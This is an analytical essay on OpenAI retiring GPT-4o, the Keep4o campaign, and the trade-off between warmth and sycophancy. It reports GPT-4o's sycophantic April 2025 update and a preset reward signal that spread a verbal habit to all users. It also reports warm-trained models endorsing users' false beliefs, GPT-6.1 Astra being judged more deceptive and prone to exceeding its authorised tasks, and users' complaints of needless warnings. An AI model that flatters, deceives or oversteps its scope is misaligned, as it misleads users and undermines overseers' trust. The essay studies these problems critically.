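| 19 December 2025 | Users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emoji | Personal settings |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational | System prompt |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more "measured and grounded" | Probably weights |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer caveats | New model |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers | Not stated |
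| 17 March 2026 | OpenAI withdraws the Nerdy preset | Preset |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant uses fewer emoji and follow-up questions | New model |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant sounds more natural | Probably weights |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol has one tone for quick and slow answers | Probably weights |
| 14 September 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety | Router |
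| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 starts answering ordinary chats | New model |

"Probably" marks an inference. For example, OpenAI made the February and May updates in the API as well as in ChatGPT. Developers normally write their own system prompts in the API, so the change was most likely in the model. Even with a new model, part of the tone can come from a new system prompt, and OpenAI rarely explains how much.

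### A warmer GPT-5

OpenAI made its first adjustment on 15 August, eight days after GPT-5 launched. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that users had found the model "too reserved and professional", so it was making the default personality warmer. It intended the change to be subtle, with GPT-5 saying things like "Good question" or "Great start", or briefly acknowledging the user's circumstances.

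In the same note, OpenAI reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy compared with GPT-5's previous personality, but it gave no scores. It defined sycophancy there as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere", whereas its definition after the April 2025 update had covered more than flattery. Small compliments are also hard to tell from flattery. Saying "Good question" is friendly when the question is good, but a model that says it to everyone is flattering most of them.

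Users who wanted more warmth than this could pick a preset personality. GPT-5 had launched with four, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, so OpenAI had planned to let users choose a tone before anyone protested. OpenAI described the default personality as clear, neutral and adaptable. Listener, "warm and laid-back", was the closest to what people missed in GPT-4o.

### Sensitive messages went to other models

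On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September Turley explained on X that ChatGPT might "switch mid-chat" to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation involved "sensitive and emotional topics". Wu quotes both statements.

When OpenAI described the system on 3 October, it gave the example of a conversation showing signs of acute distress. Turley's phrase, "sensitive and emotional topics", could also include grief, loneliness or a bad day at work, which many users attached to GPT-4o discussed with it. OpenAI did not explain in its notes which conversations the router classified as sensitive or emotional.

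With the same update, the router began sending sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead of the reasoning model when users had selected a model that did not reason, such as GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress as well as the reasoning model did, and it replied faster. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

There is a good safety argument for this policy. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations for OpenAI judged that GPT-5 gave far fewer undesirable answers about suicide than GPT-4o, and someone in a crisis is in a poor position to compare models. But the policy was hardest on the people most attached to GPT-4o. They had paid for a particular model, and ChatGPT could replace it just when they were confiding in it. To someone who thought of GPT-4o as Hugh, it could seem that a stranger had taken over the conversation. A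 visible notice at every switch would have addressed users' complaint about secrecy, but not their lack of control.

The routing also makes it harder to interpret what subscribers said about GPT-4o after September 2025. Someone who complained that the model had turned cold may have been reading replies from GPT-5.

OpenAI later dropped most of the automatic switching that had annoyed users at GPT-5's launch. In December 2025 it stopped sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, saying it wanted to maximise choice. It made the same change for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026. Both groups could still select more reasoning themselves. However, according to the September note, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

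### Rules against emotional reliance

OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the October 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*, the update produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reported that clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment and that OpenAI had trained the updated model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT.

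OpenAI also created two sets of tests, one for content that encourages unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and one for mental health. An AI grader checks each response against the company's policies. From GPT-5.1 onwards, both sets were part of the standard checks before a release.

On 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after the training update, OpenAI added a matching section, "Respect real-world ties", to the Model Spec. It was intended to help people stay connected to the world around them, including those who see ChatGPT as a kind of companion. The section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, but it does not forbid people to treat ChatGPT as a companion. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness.

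"Respect real-world ties" is a root-level section of the Model Spec, so nothing in a conversation can override it. OpenAI had introduced the name "root" in September 2025 for the highest level of authority, above the system, developer and user levels. A user may choose the Friendly preset and ask for more warmth, but ChatGPT should still not encourage that user to drop their friends. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they do not always comply. In April 2025, for example, GPT-4o broke the rules against flattery.

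Later revisions added stricter rules for teenagers. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified which kinds of relationship with the chatbot were appropriate for them. Neither announcement mentioned dropping the section on real-world ties. According to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI trained the August update of GPT-5.6 Sol not to take part in romantic role-play with users it believed were under 18, or present itself to them as a substitute for real-world relationships. The accompanying safety document, *GPT 5.6 August Updates*, included the company's first tests designed specifically for under-18s.

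On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It kept firm boundaries set by the company but retired much of the detailed style guidance (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 2026). Human agency and care bear most directly on emotional reliance. They may conflict with faithfulness, because some users clearly instruct ChatGPT to be a devoted companion, and under the new spec a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what that person values.

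### "Code Orange"

While OpenAI was writing rules against reliance, it also worried that people did not like the safer model enough. In mid-October 2025, Altman posted on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He promised that a new version, due within weeks, would let users give ChatGPT a personality more like what they had liked about GPT-4o. He wrote that ChatGPT could act like a friend for users who wanted that, and that OpenAI was not doing this to maximise usage.

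The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

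Altman's assurance and Turley's goal are difficult to reconcile. OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to give people a choice, but it was also counting on a more appealing ChatGPT to bring them back every day. Daily return was close to the measure that helped the sycophantic update win its A/B test in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries concluded that OpenAI was letting users adjust ChatGPT themselves and hoped this would keep them returning.

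The goal of raising daily use by 5% also suggests that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's manner to appeal to ordinary users, not just to Keep4o supporters. The few thousand accounts that posted under the campaign's hashtag were too small a share of ChatGPT's users to raise daily use that much.

### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, about four weeks after Altman's post. Its announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), called GPT-5.1 Instant "warmer by default and more conversational". Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) pointed out that users had formed strong attachments to ChatGPT's personality and had openly rebelled when it changed.

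OpenAI published pairs of replies to show the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Instant. When a user named Ron asked for tips on relaxing, GPT-5 began with a list. GPT-5.1 Instant gave a similar list, but began, "I've got you, Ron — that's totally normal", and mentioned everything Ron had going on lately.

Another pair of replies shows a possible drawback of warmth. A user had spilled coffee before a meeting and asked whether everyone thought they were an idiot. GPT-5 said that most people "probably didn't think that" and suggested keeping a stain remover at work. GPT-5.1 Thinking answered, "no, they didn't", and told the user that such moments make people more likeable and that carrying on with the meeting showed resilience. OpenAI picked the second reply to illustrate warmth, but it is more comforting partly because it is more certain about something the model had no way of knowing.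 The stakes here are low, and one example chosen for an advertisement is weak evidence of how often this happens.

OpenAI also revised the presets, renaming Listener to Friendly and Robot to Efficient, and adding Professional, Candid and Quirky. It kept the other two as Cynical and Nerdy. In an experiment, some users could also adjust how warm or concise ChatGPT was and how often it used emoji. By 19 December, users could set warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists separately. GPT-5.2, released on 11 December, kept what OpenAI called the "warmer, more conversational tone" of GPT-5.1.

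However, GPT-5.1's system card reported a regression on mental health and emotional reliance, according to the LessWrong post *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. The post also noted that OpenAI had changed GPT-5's handling of potentially unsafe situations far more between 15 August and 3 October than in the move to GPT-5.1. The extra warmth may have caused the regression, but OpenAI changed other things in GPT-5.1 at the same time. Willison complained that the card gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests measured beyond the names of the categories. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the lower scores came from replies like the one about the coffee or from something more dangerous.

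### Did feedback about GPT-4o "directly shape" these models?

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it wrote that feedback from the Plus and Pro users who had wanted the model back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It credited this feedback with improvements to personality, stronger support for generating creative ideas and more ways to customise ChatGPT. OpenAI also cited these improvements as grounds for retiring GPT-4o, which gave it a reason to stress the connection.

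OpenAI promoted GPT-5.1 as warmer when it came out, so the change in personality is well documented. But in the launch post, OpenAI credits "users" in general and does not mention GPT-4o. People with no attachment to GPT-4o could also have found GPT-5 too formal, so OpenAI might have made the same change without any campaign.

Customisation has a weaker connection to the protest. OpenAI released the first presets on 7 August, the day it removed GPT-4o, so feedback about the removal cannot have inspired them. That feedback could have influenced the new presets in November and the separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

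The claim that OpenAI improved creative ideation in later models is the hardest to support. OpenAI did not mention it in the GPT-5.1 launch post or in the release notes for GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The notes for GPT-5.2 Instant list improvements in finding information, how-to guides, technical writing and translation, not in the creative help a novelist would have missed from GPT-4o.

Altman's October post is better evidence than any of these documents. A month before OpenAI released GPT-5.1, and three months before it needed to justify retiring GPT-4o, he said the coming personality would be modeled on GPT-4o. What people said about GPT-4o therefore probably had some influence on GPT-5.1.

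Only OpenAI can confirm how direct this influence was. Staff may have read the complaints and decided on a friendlier tone. They may have compared trial versions of GPT-5.1 with GPT-4o, or used ratings of GPT-4o's replies as a reward signal. "Directly shaped" could describe any of these, but they would give attached users very different amounts of influence. OpenAI would also have to say how much of the change came from this feedback and how much from the push for more daily users.

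### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6

During 2026 OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's tone, not always in the same direction. The January system prompt made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Less than three weeks later, three days before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, an update made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone".

GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March, was meant to stop interrupting conversations with unnecessary caveats. OpenAI wrote that it "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that benchmarks do not always capture such problems. Two weeks later, OpenAI reduced the model's use of phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which encouraged people to send another message. Staff had objected to similar behavior in the sycophantic update almost a year earlier.

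GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May. It used fewer gratuitous emoji and asked fewer unnecessary questions, but it made more use of what ChatGPT knew about the user. For Plus and Pro subscribers, it could draw on past chats, files and a connected Gmail account. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) warned that the changes could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. They may also make the model more sycophantic, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately more often when they had a profile of the user. But better memory gives attached users some of the continuity they wanted, because a new model can remember their projects and their family's names even if it does not sound like the old one.

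With a June update, OpenAI wanted GPT-5.5 Instant to adapt, instead of repeating itself, when users pushed back on an answer. With another in August, it wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to offer "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful". Both goals are sensible, but it is hard to decide when a chatbot should give way, because that depends on whether the user is right.

The August update also made it harder to notice which model was answering. Previously, quick and slow answers could come from models with different styles. After the update, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for both in the Plus and Pro plans, and said that asking for more thought should not feel "like you're switching to a different model". Since June, the main menu for these subscribers had offered levels of effort, such as Instant, Medium and High. People are less likely to become attached to a particular model if they rarely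 see its name, although they can still become attached to ChatGPT.

GPT-6 reached ordinary chats on 7 October 2026. Users on the Free and low-cost Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and other paying users got GPT-6 Sol. In its release note, OpenAI described diagrams, calculators and other interactive elements, and a model that can begin answering before it has finished thinking, but promised nothing about personality. OpenAI had stopped advertising extra warmth in its new default models after GPT-5.2. It described them as more natural, accurate or focused, and left users who wanted a warmer ChatGPT to turn up the warmth setting themselves.

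### How one preset affected everyone

The presets let people choose a distinctive character for themselves, but an odd fault in OpenAI's models showed that these characters could also affect users who hadn't chosen them.

After GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits that might explain this and found, among other things, that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. The habit grew with later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced it to the Nerdy preset, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other ChatGPT responses.

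The preset's written instructions called for playful language, but they do not fully explain the goblins. OpenAI had also trained its models to play the Nerdy character, using a reward signal that scored how well they did it. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem, which nobody had intended.

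OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as training went on, mentions of these creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. The habit could then reinforce itself, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers in further training. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy preset in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so it still had the habit, even though OpenAI never offered the preset with that model. OpenAI also had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the creatures.

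Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a trait that matters more could spread the same way. If OpenAI rewards its models for playing a very affectionate Friendly character, they could also become more affectionate with people who never chose that preset. OpenAI has not reported this, but it now knows that a reward limited to one preset can change the model for everyone.

### Can a model be warm without being sycophantic?

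A chatbot can be warm without agreeing with the user, just as a doctor can kindly tell a patient that they are wrong about a medicine. Cheng and colleagues showed this in an experiment by rewording a chatbot's replies to be friendlier without changing the advice. A company that trains a model to be warm has less control, because training can change the advice as well.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to write warmer and more empathetic replies, then compared each with its original version. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. These models more often promoted conspiracy theories, got facts wrong and gave poor medical advice, and they were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded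 sad.

The warm models still did well on standard benchmarks, so a company relying on those could miss the rise in errors. Models trained to be colder did not show the same rise, which makes it unlikely that the extra training alone caused it.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that a warmer GPT-5 was no more sycophantic, because the training was different. OpenAI made a small change to a model that it also trained to be accurate and safe, while Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth without adding anything to protect accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows that training for warmth can make a model less reliable, but not that every warm model must be unreliable.

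OpenAI has published too little to show that it has solved the problem. It gave no scores for the August 2025 test, which used a narrow definition of sycophancy. A year later, the company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol made factual errors much less often than GPT-5.5 Instant on financial, medical and legal questions. Those results show better accuracy, but not how the model responds when someone is upset and mistaken at the same time. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that this is the case to test, and it is common among people who turn to a chatbot for comfort.

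### The model OpenAI held back

In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o because users liked it, despite its specialists' misgivings. But in September 2026, it shelved the planned October release of a more powerful model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

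This time OpenAI had formal tests that a model could fail, and it was willing to delay a flagship model because of them. The decision had little effect on ordinary ChatGPT users. That autumn OpenAI released two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol and Terra, for work and coding, and most chats ran on GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

The problems were also different. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. After the April 2025 update, OpenAI had promised to block a release over a model's personality even if users preferred it. The Astra decision did not test that promise.

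## Why did the campaign fail to stop the 2026 retirement?

By January 2026 OpenAI believed it had built good enough replacements for GPT-4o. On 29 January it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5. OpenAI said it was doing so then because it had made the improvements prompted by feedback about GPT-4o, and only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that retiring old models would let staff concentrate on the ones most people used.

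The announcement did not give harm as a reason. But in a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, people briefed on the decision said officials had raised it in internal meetings. By their account, OpenAI was dropping GPT-4o partly because it found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT, and lawyers suing the company said their cases had pushed it to act. The lawyers have an interest in saying so, and the insiders mentioned harm rather than litigation.

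Both sets of reasons may be true. Subscribers could have saved GPT-4o by using it more if low use had been the only problem, but heavier use would have made OpenAI more anxious to remove the model if the company considered it dangerous.

### Fifteen days' notice

In August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any removal. During a livestreamed Q&A in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that paying adults would keep the model, at least for now, and that he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models people liked more.

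On 18 November OpenAI told developers that it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's copy of the version in ChatGPT, on 17 February 2026. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, a spokesperson stressed that the date applied only to the API and that the company had announced no schedule for ChatGPT. On 29 January OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, four days before the API shutdown. ChatGPT subscribers got 15 days' notice, compared with 91 for developers.

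OpenAI expected some users to be upset, and staff worked on how to break the news respectfully. In a help document published with the announcement, the company acknowledged that losing a familiar experience could feel "frustrating or disappointing". Many GPT-4o users wrote on social media that removing the model the day before Valentine's Day felt like a cruel joke on people in romantic relationships with it.

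The protest was louder than in August. Wu found that posts under the campaign's hashtag rose quickly after the announcement, peaked around 13 February and stayed high for some time. When Altman appeared live on the podcast TBPN on 6 February, a co-host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman did not discuss the retirement but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

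More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". The largest petition began in April 2025, before OpenAI first removed the model, and had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026, according to 量子位. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o on schedule. Two weeks later, about thirty people held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards, several hundred paper cranes and printed messages about how the model had helped its users.

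### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI did not say how many people made up the 0.1%, or whether it was a share of daily or weekly users. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. The Journal wrote that the figure could mean hundreds of thousands. The highest estimate, 800,000, is 0.1% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported in October 2025.

The lowest estimate is slightly too low to be possible if ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users. Each weekly user opens ChatGPT on at least one day of the week, so the average day must have between about 114 million users (800 million ÷ 7) and 800 million. That makes 0.1% of daily users between about 114,000 and 800,000 people, depending on how often people return. If the average user opened ChatGPT on half the days of the week, it would be 400,000.

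That number is for a single day, and people who chose GPT-4o only occasionally would be missing from most days' counts. If 200,000 people selected it each day, and each person did so three days a week, about 467,000 different people (200,000 × 7 ÷ 3) would have used it over the week.

The percentage also includes many people who had no access to GPT-4o, since only paying users had been able to select it since August. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users, and if 10% paid, it would be 1%. The 0.1% shows that GPT-4o accounted for little of ChatGPT's total use, but it doesn't show how many free users would have chosen it.

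Even subscribers had to find GPT-4o in a submenu for each new chat, and since September OpenAI had been sending some of their sensitive messages to other models. A petition published on 2 February raised these objections to the 0.1% figure. Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026) quoted a customer of three years who complained that OpenAI had heavily restricted GPT-4o, and that messages about Airbnb triggered warnings only with that model. Anyone who gave up on GPT-4o for this reason would appear in OpenAI's figures as having moved on.

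Still, the figure is relevant to how many people the retirement would disrupt. Even if 2% of subscribers chose GPT-4o on a typical day, 98% did not. The potential loss of revenue was also limited. If 200,000 people on the $20-a-month plan had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $48 million a year, and some would surely have stayed. To measure how many people preferred GPT-4o, OpenAI would have had to offer it to a random group of users, including free ones, as prominently as GPT-5.2.

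### What had changed since August?

The two removals differed in at least five ways that could have affected OpenAI's decision.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | None for most ChatGPT users | 15 days |
| **Replacement** | GPT-5, less agreeable by design, with four presets | GPT-5.2, with a warmer default, more presets and separate warmth controls |
| **People affected** | Most of about 700 million weekly users, who had GPT-4o as their default | Subscribers still choosing it, roughly 114,000 to 800,000 a day |
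| **Legal exposure** | Families were only beginning to sue | A judge had combined 13 cases |
| **Cost of keeping it** | Chips were very scarce, but OpenAI was still running the model for Pro users and developers | The fixed costs served far fewer people, and the API copy was about to close |

The fifteen days' notice both helped and hurt the campaign. It gave supporters time to organise, which may partly explain why they posted more. But the first removal had angered people partly because it was sudden, which Altman had admitted was a mistake. In February campaigners could complain that the notice was too short, but this was a weaker grievance than getting no notice at all.

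The campaign probably lost some supporters to the newer models. In August, many people simply disliked GPT-5's manner, and bringing back GPT-4o was the quickest way to satisfy them. By February, they could choose the Friendly preset or turn up the warmth instead. The people who kept campaigning were more likely to want GPT-4o itself, which no preset could provide.

By 2026, OpenAI also knew much more about demand. When Altman gave way in August 2025, the company had barely a day of data and could not tell how many silent users agreed with the protesters. It then had almost six months to watch which models people chose. The 0.1% figure underestimates how many people liked GPT-4o, but OpenAI could tell from it that most users would notice nothing on 13 February.

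OpenAI's legal risk had grown since Altman said publicly in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, because continuing to sell a product after such a statement makes a plaintiff's case easier. OpenAI has not said that this risk influenced the decision, but it would have been a strong reason not to make an exception for GPT-4o.

Much of the work of maintaining a model costs the same however few people use it. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists customer support, evaluation and safety monitoring, along with the drawback of a more cluttered menu. If nine in ten users leave, the cost of this work per remaining user becomes ten times as large. But cost did not force OpenAI to act on 13 February. OpenAI let business and education customers use GPT-4o in Custom GPTs for another seven weeks, so it could have offered individual subscribers a longer transition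 too.

Any of these differences could help explain why OpenAI gave way the first time but not the second. Nearly all of them made retirement easier in February, and they changed together, so it is impossible to tell from two cases which one mattered most. Isolating the effect of the lawsuits, for instance, would require a case in which OpenAI faced the same suits over a model that hundreds of millions of people still used.

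OpenAI also retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 13 February, with the same notice, although neither had a similar reputation for harming people. Low use was apparently enough for a model to be removed from ChatGPT. Concern about harm may have mattered more when campaigners asked for an exception for GPT-4o.

### How much notice did other models get?

GPT-4o's users had less warning than users of some later models. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 and o3, which by then were also available only to paying users through a settings menu. It gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, without explaining the difference. OpenAI may have given longer notice in response to February's complaints, though it did not say so.

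| Model | Where it was retired | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | ChatGPT | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 90 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 91 days |
| Last two GPT-4o snapshots | API | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | API | 183 days |

Users who switched to a newer model did not keep it for long. OpenAI had presented GPT-5.1 as partly shaped by feedback about GPT-4o, but it removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. Anyone who had switched to it when GPT-4o was retired had to switch again 26 days later. GPT-5.5, whose Instant version had become the default in May, was removed on 14 October, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

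### The last copies in the API

After February, users could still reach GPT-4o's 2024 snapshots through the API. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some had started setting up their own versions on their computers before the retirement, using the API and training them with the original model. They could keep a familiar character's name, instructions and saved conversations, but not the ChatGPT version of the model.

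OpenAI closed GPT-4o's launch snapshot on 23 October 2026. On 14 October it had announced that the other two snapshots would close on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six it normally promises. Digital Matters pointed out that the company gave no reason. The same announcement covered GPT-4.1 and two smaller models, so worries about GPT-4o in particular are unlikely to explain the short notice. In an email announcing an earlier batch of API shutdowns, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models.

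Few developers protested in public. On OpenAI's developer forum, a poster complained that the January shutdown lacked the required notice, but the thread had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. In another thread, which had eight replies, a poster asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there was "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. It costs less per token, but it reasons before answering by default, which can make replies slower and use more tokens. Customised versions of GPT-4o will stop working on the same day as the snapshots they are based on, so a developer who has trained one to play a particular character will lose that version too. On 4 December 2026, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the January shutdown as going ahead. The remaining speech and transcription models with GPT-4o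 in their names are due to close by 26 February. After that, developers may only be able to use a retired version by arranging dedicated computing capacity through OpenAI's sales team.

### Should OpenAI publish the weights?

As access narrowed, some campaigners stopped asking OpenAI to run GPT-4o and began asking for the model itself. The 2 February petition asked for GPT-4o's weights and architecture under a licence for non-commercial research. In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital-rights organisation, asked for the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, which also permits commercial use.

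量子位 reported that on 7 October a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed what they called an archive-style release. Under the proposal, OpenAI would adopt a policy for models it no longer develops and publish the weights under a suitable licence, but keep its training data, internal tools and post-training methods. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a finished dish without the recipe. They also accused OpenAI of retiring GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

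This demand attracted far less support than the call for access. The February petition for the weights had 472 signatures by October, about a fiftieth of the number on the largest petition to keep the model. Its supporters also gave different reasons. In Wu's data, 27% of posts asking for long-term preservation or independent use appealed to public value and 15% to trust or a relationship. Among posts asking for access, 12% appealed to public value and 25% to trust or a relationship.

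The best argument for publishing the model is that no later business decision could take it away. OpenAI would not have to run it, and researchers could study the version at the centre of the dispute, which nobody outside the company can now test.

OpenAI has accepted part of the general case for open weights. In early 2025, Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing them, according to Willison, though he said not all his colleagues agreed. When OpenAI released gpt-oss that August, it promoted open models in *Open weights and AI for all* as a way to use AI while keeping sensitive information under local control. A user attached to GPT-4o might want the same privacy for years of personal conversations.

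The opensource4o coalition argued that releasing GPT-4o would be safe because OpenAI's August 2024 safety report had rated it a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. That is a reasonable point about catastrophic misuse, especially since GPT-4o would give a hacker little help beyond what much stronger open models now provide. One of these is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and which OpenAI's Dean Ball considered competitive with the best American models. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that Ball called the open approach a risk that makes AI "ungovernable", but also said he might accept this level of added risk from an open-weight model.

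The ratings are much less reassuring about the harms in the lawsuits. None of the three categories covers emotional dependence or delusions, and the report came out seven months before the version the coalition wants. The comparison with other open models doesn't help much here either. Campaigners say no other model can replace GPT-4o for them. If they are right, publishing it would create a risk for attached users that existing open models do not.

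Releasing the weights would also take away OpenAI's means of limiting the damage. It can currently send a conversation about suicide to another model, apply stricter rules to teenagers, or withdraw a bad update. Anyone with the weights could run GPT-4o without these protections, or train it to be more flattering. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open source reasoning LLM without usage restrictions* reports that Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI named hostile fine-tuning, meaning further training for harmful purposes, as a particular risk of open models. If OpenAI found GPT-4o hard to contain on its own servers, it would have even less control over copies it could not recall.

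A research-only licence would reduce some of these risks, but copies could still leak. Giving vetted researchers access on computers that OpenAI controls would be safer and would allow independent tests of the March 2025 version, but it wouldn't help users who want a companion back.

### Keeping a model without publishing it

The July coalition also made a more modest request, asking OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights if it had not decided whether to publish them.

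Anthropic made a similar promise about its own models in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), saying it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also acknowledged that some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and published a trial support page for people changing models. The promise costs little because it covers only storage. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to the tracker *Anthropic models*.

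Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired on 5 January 2026, five weeks before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. All paying users can still select it in Anthropic's chatbot, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company chose this model partly because many users loved it, but does not promise to keep other models available in the same way.

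Anthropic's decision to keep Opus 3 available to subscribers after its retirement shows that an AI company can do much of what Keep4o's supporters had asked of OpenAI. However, Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it was the company's most aligned model at release, while OpenAI's officials regarded GPT-4o as hard to make safe. A policy of keeping popular models only if the company also trusts them could therefore have kept Opus 3 available and still led to GPT-4o's retirement.

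In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights until it was safe to publish them. This could protect GPT-4o from deletion without putting it back into use. As of 11 October 2026, OpenAI had not responded to the campaigners' request for a promise to keep the model, according to 量子位.

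## How can a small group of attached users affect a later model?

The Keep4o campaign failed to keep GPT-4o available, but its supporters may still have influenced the models that replaced it. OpenAI could have used their ratings in training, and text from their conversations or posts could have entered later training data. Their usage patterns could have affected the tests that OpenAI uses to choose between candidate models. ChatGPT could also have adapted to each of them through memory and settings, and they could have put public pressure on OpenAI's managers. OpenAI has confirmed only some of this, and a small group has far more influence through some of these routes than others.

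### Ratings

OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It has not published how much such ratings counted in training later models. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5 came out, the company had already changed how it used feedback because of the April update. It was also trying to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

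Suppose ChatGPT had a million users and 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people, were attached to GPT-4o. That is the share of users who, according to OpenAI, still chose the model each day in January 2026. If each attached user gave 20 ratings and everyone else gave one, the group would supply 20,000 of 1,019,000 ratings, or about 2%. In general, if a group makes up a share p of users and rates k times as often as other people, its share of all ratings is

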